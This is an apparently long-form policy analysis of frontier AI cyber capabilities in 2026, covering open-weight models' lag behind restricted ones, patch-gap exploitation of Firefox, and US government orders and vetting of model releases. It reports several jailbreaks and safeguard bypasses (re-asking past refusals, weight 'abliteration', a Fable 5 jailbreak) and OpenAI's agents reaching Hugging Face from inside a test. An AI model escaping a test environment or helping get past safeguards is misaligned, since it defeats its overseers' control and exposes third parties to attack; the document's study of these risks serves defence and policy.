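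Both systems are weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the culprit. OpenAI would still learn the category and severity, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe a procedure for customers who ignore its flags. Attackers who use keys from many companies may also be harder to recognise if each company's records are stored separately, because no investigator sees them all together.

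Individuals have fewer choices because subscribers to Anthropic's consumer plans, even paid ones, cannot move their records to their own storage. Monitoring can also reach people who never chose to use Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. While investigating, Anthropic found surveillance footage and working passwords in the forwarded material.

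On 7 October Anthropic's new system was still "expected later this fall", according to Help Net Security. Until it arrives, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Organisations approved for Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero retention can keep that arrangement in the Cyber Verification Program. These organisations are probably established companies with little reason to attack anyone. But anyone who stole one of their keys would get a model with fewer restrictions, and by Anthropic's own account its monitoring would be least able to notice.

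## How soon is the same capability available without controls?

A provider cannot monitor an attacker who runs an open-weight model. Once such a model can do what a restricted one can, the restriction prevents much less harm. People who would withhold a strong model expect defenders to have time to make important repairs before open-weight models catch up, while those who would restrict less expect that to happen too soon for the delay to be worthwhile.

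Their disagreement is partly about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what attackers can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

The second term is never zero, because attackers already have their own skills, older models and any open-weight models they can download. When somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model, the second term rises and the marginal risk of releasing a comparable model falls. This fall doesn't make anyone safer. Total harm may be rising while each developer truthfully says its own release would add little. For example, if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can point to the other and claim to have added nothing.

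The value of a restriction is then roughly:

(harm prevented per month × months until an uncontrolled equivalent appears) + later harm prevented by repairs made in that time − harm to defenders left without the model

Nobody has reliable numbers for the harm, but several organisations have estimated the number of months.

### AISI's study of the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

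AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest 18 needed only a technical background, and the hardest eight needed ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was the cyber range, where each model had ten attempts at The Last Ones, which has 32 steps.

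On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Both lagged further behind on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of a weaker Claude model released seven months before it.

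AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the cyber range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck on a range lacks the hacking skill or cannot keep a long plan going.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts wouldn't help with a step beyond the model's ability. Safeguards barely slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

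AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, and the study doesn't show how far open-weight models lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* provides a little evidence. It reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. If that is right, restrictions on biology may not delay access much longer than those on cybersecurity, and there is far less that defenders can fix in the meantime.

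AISI also says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden improvement it saw in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro equalled all came out before that improvement. Evidence on whether open-weight models would match it appeared within two months.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it between those dates. Their results, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggest that Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview.

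One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It measures how far a model progresses from triggering a flaw to running code of its choice, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

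On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6. That again implies a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, only three months after AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. An attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed, at least against a network that doesn't react to the failures. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

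GLM-5.3 followed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of how well it thought the model could find and exploit flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai spent the time on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them.

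Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and reported the results in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers now have a model like Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show that either model is better.

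GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many competitors to need another 6 to 12 months to reach Mythos Preview's level. GLM-5.3 reached it on this benchmark less than three months later.

Anthropic also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into an exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention. This is much easier than finding new flaws, but it is enough to attack people who have not installed their updates.

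Z.ai built safeguards into GLM-5.3, but Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic's researchers also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals. Kumari notes that this "abliterated" version could still do most of its normal tasks.

Anthropic has an interest in these conclusions because it competes with Z.ai and because a dangerous open-weight model makes Anthropic's own restrictions look responsible. Others have partly confirmed the conclusions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

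The security firm Irregular found a larger gap on multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 scenarios at least once, compared with nine of ten for GPT-6 Astra in a similar but not identical test. A model can therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits for one browser engine and still trail the best models at carrying out a whole attack.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability score and has a separate version for cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3's score on the cybersecurity version matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The table compares this with the other estimates, including CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. In that assessment, as on AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6.

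| Source | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | about 4 months |
| The Straits Times, on the US estimate | GLM-5.3 | US government assessment | about 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber score | 6 to 7 months |

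The estimates agree fairly well, considering how much the tests differ, but they do not show that the lag will keep shrinking. When Edwards and Emberson (2026) updated Epoch AI's figures in May, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, the lag across all abilities had grown slightly, from three months to four.

The lag also depends on what providers do. If competitors can distill a hosted model, giving the public access to it may make an equivalent model without controls available sooner.

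Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security. He bases this on open-weight models lagging by four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would mean between January and March 2027.

### What defenders can repair in six months

Glasswing's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July, an average of about 3,900 for each of the 33 survey reports. An earlier figure of more than 10,000 by late May covered only flaws of high or critical severity, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, so part of the increase may come from counting less serious ones.

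Both figures count discoveries, not repairs. Even if the partners had repaired 5,000 of the 129,000, that would be less than 4%.

A simple calculation shows how repair time reduces the value of a lead. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate from the day they get a restricted model, and each flaw takes the same time from discovery to an installed patch. A repair is in time if users have it before an uncontrolled equivalent appears. Then:

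share repaired in time = (length of lead − repair time) ÷ length of lead

| Length of lead | Repair takes 1 month | Repair takes 3 months | Repair takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 months | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 months | 90% | 70% | 50% |

With a four-month lead and a three-month repair time, only 25% of the flaws are repaired in time. Cutting the repair time to one month raises this to 75%, slightly more than extending the lead to ten months would. Faster repair may also be easier to achieve than a longer lead, since no provider can stop a competitor from publishing weights.

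The calculation assumes that defenders can work on every flaw as soon as they find it. If they find flaws faster than they can fix them, a backlog builds up. For example, if defenders find 20,000 flaws a month and can repair 5,000, 90,000 will be waiting after six months. A better model or more users would only add to the backlog, unless they also helped with repairs.

Defenders can still gain a lot from those six months if they repair the right flaws first. Suppose 5% of the flaws in this example would be useful to an attacker. That is 1,000 a month, well within the defenders' capacity, so they could repair all the dangerous ones even if they left most of the queue unrepaired. The number of unrepaired flaws is therefore a poor measure of the remaining danger unless one also knows how serious they are. It is hard to tell which flaws are dangerous, but a restricted model that can build working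 exploits helps with that.

Even exploitable flaws can take months to repair. In the first ten days after OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel, 61 of 948 exploitable flaws received patches. At that rate, patching the rest would take almost five more months, about as long as the current lag, and people would then still have to install the updates. The rate may well change, slowing if the easy flaws were patched first or rising if maintainers get help.

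### Patches as instructions for attackers

Firefox is one of the best-documented examples of what early access can do. Mozilla searched the browser with Mythos Preview and, according to SecureWorld, found 271 flaws in an early build. Some were sandbox escapes. A browser processes each web page in a sandbox, an isolated part of the program, so that a malicious page can't reach the rest of the computer. Testers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input until it crashes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that fuzzing seldom finds sandbox escapes and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

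In the autumn, an open-weight model broke into the same browser. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period between developers publishing the code of a security fix and users receiving the update, when anyone can read the fix and work out what was wrong.

Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. Without human help, the model picked out the changes that fixed security flaws, used them to work out what the flaws were, and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this cost about $1,000 for each of the six versions the model attacked. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that each attack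 took 12 to 48 hours.

The published fixes alone were not enough. Each time, the model also rediscovered an unpublished sandbox escape, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Months of searching with a stronger model had missed this flaw, even though a freely available model could find it. But Mozilla stopped this particular attack with a single fix.

The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. This suggests that some widely used software can withstand the open-weight models of late 2026, though the researchers caution that better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

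Defenders who find many flaws also have to publish many fixes, and each fix gives attackers a chance to exploit the flaw on systems that haven't been updated. For these flaws, the lag between closed and open-weight models hardly matters, because defenders have only hours or days to get a published fix installed. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, which is consistent with the 12 to 48 hours that GLM-5.3 needed. Software makers can help by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. The researchers also advise them not to publish fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

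### Whether a short lead is worth having

On the optimistic reading, even a four-month lead prevents some attacks and gives defenders time to repair flaws. Each new model also renews the lead. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, defenders with the newest model can keep searching for flaws with a better tool than attackers can download. They stay ahead as long as they repair the serious flaws in less than five months.

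Organisations outside the programme can also use the time to improve their defences, without access to Mythos or Astra. Haigh recommends that they take unnecessary systems off the internet, use passkeys, keep tested backups, and replace equipment that they cannot patch or monitor. Many organisations have such work to do. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

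On the pessimistic reading, the lead goes mostly to organisations that were already well protected. A partner's repairs to Linux or Firefox help everyone, but they don't fix a hospital's badly configured network or a program that only one factory uses. The people who run those systems have to wait until the capability reaches them, and by then attackers have it too. Z.ai made a similar argument, which also helps promote its product, when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted advanced defensive tools to reach open-source developers and small security teams rather than stay under the control of a few closed-model companies.

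Open-weight models reduce both the harm a restriction prevents and the harm it does to excluded defenders. On 23 November the security firm A Security published a test in which models looked for planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models found fewer and cost between $9.54 and $31.85. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that these costs leave out parts of a full scan. The test also included no Claude model. But it suggests a small team can already do some useful work with a cheap model that no provider can change or withdraw.

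The pessimistic reading is most convincing for work that open-weight models already do well, such as finding flaws in ordinary web applications, where a restriction does little except inconvenience the people who obey it. It is least convincing for long attacks on defended networks, where GLM-5.3 is still far behind GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's results. Restricting Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits made sense in April but was much harder to justify by October. A similar restriction on Astra's strongest abilities could still give defenders several months.

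## Who decides when access opens, narrows or ends?

If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, someone has to keep checking whether a restriction is still worthwhile. American companies made these decisions themselves until June 2026, when the US government made one for Anthropic. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused the suspension of general access to a model.

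### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

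Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had heard about the Amazon researchers' method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the letter's legal grounds suggest what they feared. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule for cases where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give this fear some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in every country.

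The department's authority to impose the controls was also doubtful. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let it control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it could not already do so. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order, but the controls lasted only 18 days, and a full judgment usually takes much longer.

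David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of technology and science advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks added that there was some truth in the warning. Sacks has a point, because a company that calls its model dangerous should expect officials to react when they hear that its safeguards have failed. That helps explain why the government acted quickly, but it is a weaker explanation for why Fable 5 stayed offline so long.

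Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Its statement did not mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of the flaws in Amazon's report, a fact Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. Weaker models could write the same code, but the omission shows why somebody other than the developer should check such a report. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

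Some critics suspected a political motive behind the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites this dispute as a reason to distrust the administration, though it accepts that the order may have been legitimate. Two weeks after the order, the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model, which makes simple retaliation less likely. But Anthropic had already launched its model, and it received an order rather than a request.

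### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" without a licence. These were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could use the model too. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for four days the only version in use was Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known customers more than they trusted Anthropic's filters.

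The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also announced four commitments to the government:

- Testing before release. When a model is a major advance in an area that matters for national security, designated agencies get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's technical staff work alongside them.
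- Sharing information. Anthropic notifies the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, lets it test new safeguards, and shows it threat reports before publishing them.
- Joint research. Anthropic sets up teams for the government's research priorities and provides computing power for its tests.
- A common standard. Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on voluntary security and testing standards for all developers of frontier models.

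Anthropic did not specify how long the agencies would have to run their tests or promise to wait for their approval. If the agencies found a serious weakness, they could stop the release only by persuading Anthropic or issuing another order. Anthropic wants regulation to make such rules binding on all frontier developers. Otherwise, a less careful competitor could gain customers by releasing its model sooner.

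### Voluntary vetting and GPT-5.6 Sol

Trump had signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for vetting models:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Agencies measure those abilities with classified tests.
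2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure with early access.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the public must wait after that. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order rules out using its vetting provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

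GPT-5.6 Sol went through much the same process before the system existed. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the administration's request, it instead gave access to about 20 customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reports that OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default" and called it a temporary step. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

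OpenAI supported government testing. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that on the day of the order, the company called for independent audits and mandatory tests of the most powerful models before release. It adds that such rules would favour large companies that can afford them. But in June, OpenAI objected to officials controlling access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, made a similar complaint, telling O'Brien that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, with no law or oversight behind it.

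The left-leaning Center for American Progress says the result is effectively a licensing system, because a developer that has just seen a competitor's product shut down will hesitate to refuse a request. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with this, since it complied with a process it disliked, but nobody knows what the administration would have done if OpenAI had refused. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute also warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with it.

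### The framework since August

The administration finished the vetting framework in August, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which cited a White House official who gave no details. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could no longer test American models before their release. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

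The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that research centres with long-term government funding, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The extra step would add time and cost but give the agencies an opinion from assessors with nothing to gain from the result. The article also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, because a rejected hospital or utility currently has no standard to appeal to.

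A separate agreement is further along. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed an AI accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House described controls meant to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. These address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but not customers who deliberately misuse a model.

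### Leaving the decision to the company

A developer has the most evidence because it has the unfiltered model, its own test results and the records of what users do. It can also act fastest. Anthropic closed two models on the day it received the order. But this speed only helps if the company is willing to act, and officials say Anthropic refused to close the models until they forced it to.

Companies' incentives also favour release. A company loses sales if it wrongly delays a model, while most of the harm from a wrongful release falls on other people. In June both OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring stock market listings, which made delays more expensive. Each company also writes its own safety framework, interprets it and can revise it. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical and was ready to release it to everyone, but the government was more cautious.

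### A government before release

Government testers have no sales to lose, and they may know about threats that a company does not. A mistake before release also disrupts customers less than a sudden recall, because they have not yet built their work around the model. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 Sol but did not lose a tool they already depended on.

The delay still leaves defenders with less time. If competitors will publish an equivalent open-weight model in four months whatever the government does, a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of that lead before any defender outside the government could start work. Officials could avoid much of this loss by giving the model to trusted partners during the review, which the order allows because 30 days is a maximum.

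Testing before release also provides only limited evidence. The US government, AISI and several private firms helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its launch, but the technique that led the government to restrict the model became known only after release.

The American testing centre, CAISI, is also small and unstable. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. More recently, the White House asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous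 former officials. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress the centre's findings, though others think the centre might gain influence and money.

A decision about public release doesn't cover how a company uses the model internally. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy and contain their models. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from inside a test, so stricter vetting of public releases would not have stopped them.

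### A government after release

A government that waits until after release to decide can use evidence from real users. But by then people depend on the model, so a mistaken closure does more damage. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. They recommend that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. A country that does so will depend less on American decisions, but American monitoring will cover less of its people's use of AI.

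Even so, weak evidence can justify a short closure, because a provider can reopen a hosted model but cannot take back exploits. Keeping it closed makes sense as long as:

chance that the failure is serious × harm prevented per day > loss to honest users per day

For example, if a serious failure would hypothetically cause $50 million of harm a day and a closure costs honest users $2 million a day, the model should stay closed while the estimated chance of a serious failure is above 4%. The decision needs frequent review because that estimate can change quickly. If testers lower it from 10% to 1% in the first week, the government should reopen the model then. The June order had no end date and no published test for lifting it, so outsiders could not tell whether it lasted 18 days because of continuing danger or slow negotiations.

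The European Union has a more formal process. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

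The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce it. It may first hold talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. This process is much more accountable than a letter that takes effect on a Friday evening, but it would probably be too slow to stop an attack that takes hours.

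A European restriction would also only partly protect Europe. If the model stayed available elsewhere, an attacker outside the EU could still use it against a hospital in Lyon. The Commission's power is most useful as leverage, because a developer that wants to keep its European customers may improve its safeguards everywhere.

### What outside testers need

Whoever decides needs to know whether the safeguards work, and the developer's own assurance is weak evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outside testers need from a company. It covers tests of a model's abilities, but most of its points also apply to tests of safeguards.

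Testers first need suitable access to the model. Black-box access, which only lets them send requests and read the answers, is enough to look for jailbreaks. Testers learn much more if the company also supplies a version that does not refuse requests and has its classifiers switched off, because comparing the two versions shows how much the safeguards withhold. In June, testers with both versions could have tried Amazon's technique on difficult software and compared the results with the unprotected model's. This would have addressed the main point in dispute, which was whether the technique gave users Mythos-level help.

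Grey-box access also shows testers some of the model's internal values, and white-box access lets them examine the whole model and train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access when a model is a large step beyond earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the test results. Fable 5 met both conditions.

Testers also need information about the product, such as how the company will configure it and what its own tests found. Without this, they may spend time on weaknesses the company already knows about. They may also test settings that differ from the ones customers will get, which matters when the company uses different filters for each access tier.

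Evaluators often have little time to test a model. AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 working days. AISI needed days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak to longer tasks, so a two-day test could have missed that more dangerous version.

Testers also need to make enough attempts, and a company's ordinary usage limits can prevent this. If testers try 300 times and always fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. After 30,000 failures, the upper limit falls to 0.01%, and the same attacker would have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding. This calculation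 assumes that the attacker uses the same kinds of technique as the testers, and a new technique could work far more often.

Giving outsiders this much access is risky because people who study a classifier closely learn how to get past it, and their notes would be valuable to a thief. Charnock and colleagues recommend controlled access through the company's own servers, accounts that expire automatically, and records of everything the testers do. They consider these risks manageable, since other industries already let auditors see sensitive material under similar rules.

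The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Such access also does little to help the public if the results stay private. The public learned of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic's own announcement, which did not include the test methods or the number of attempts.
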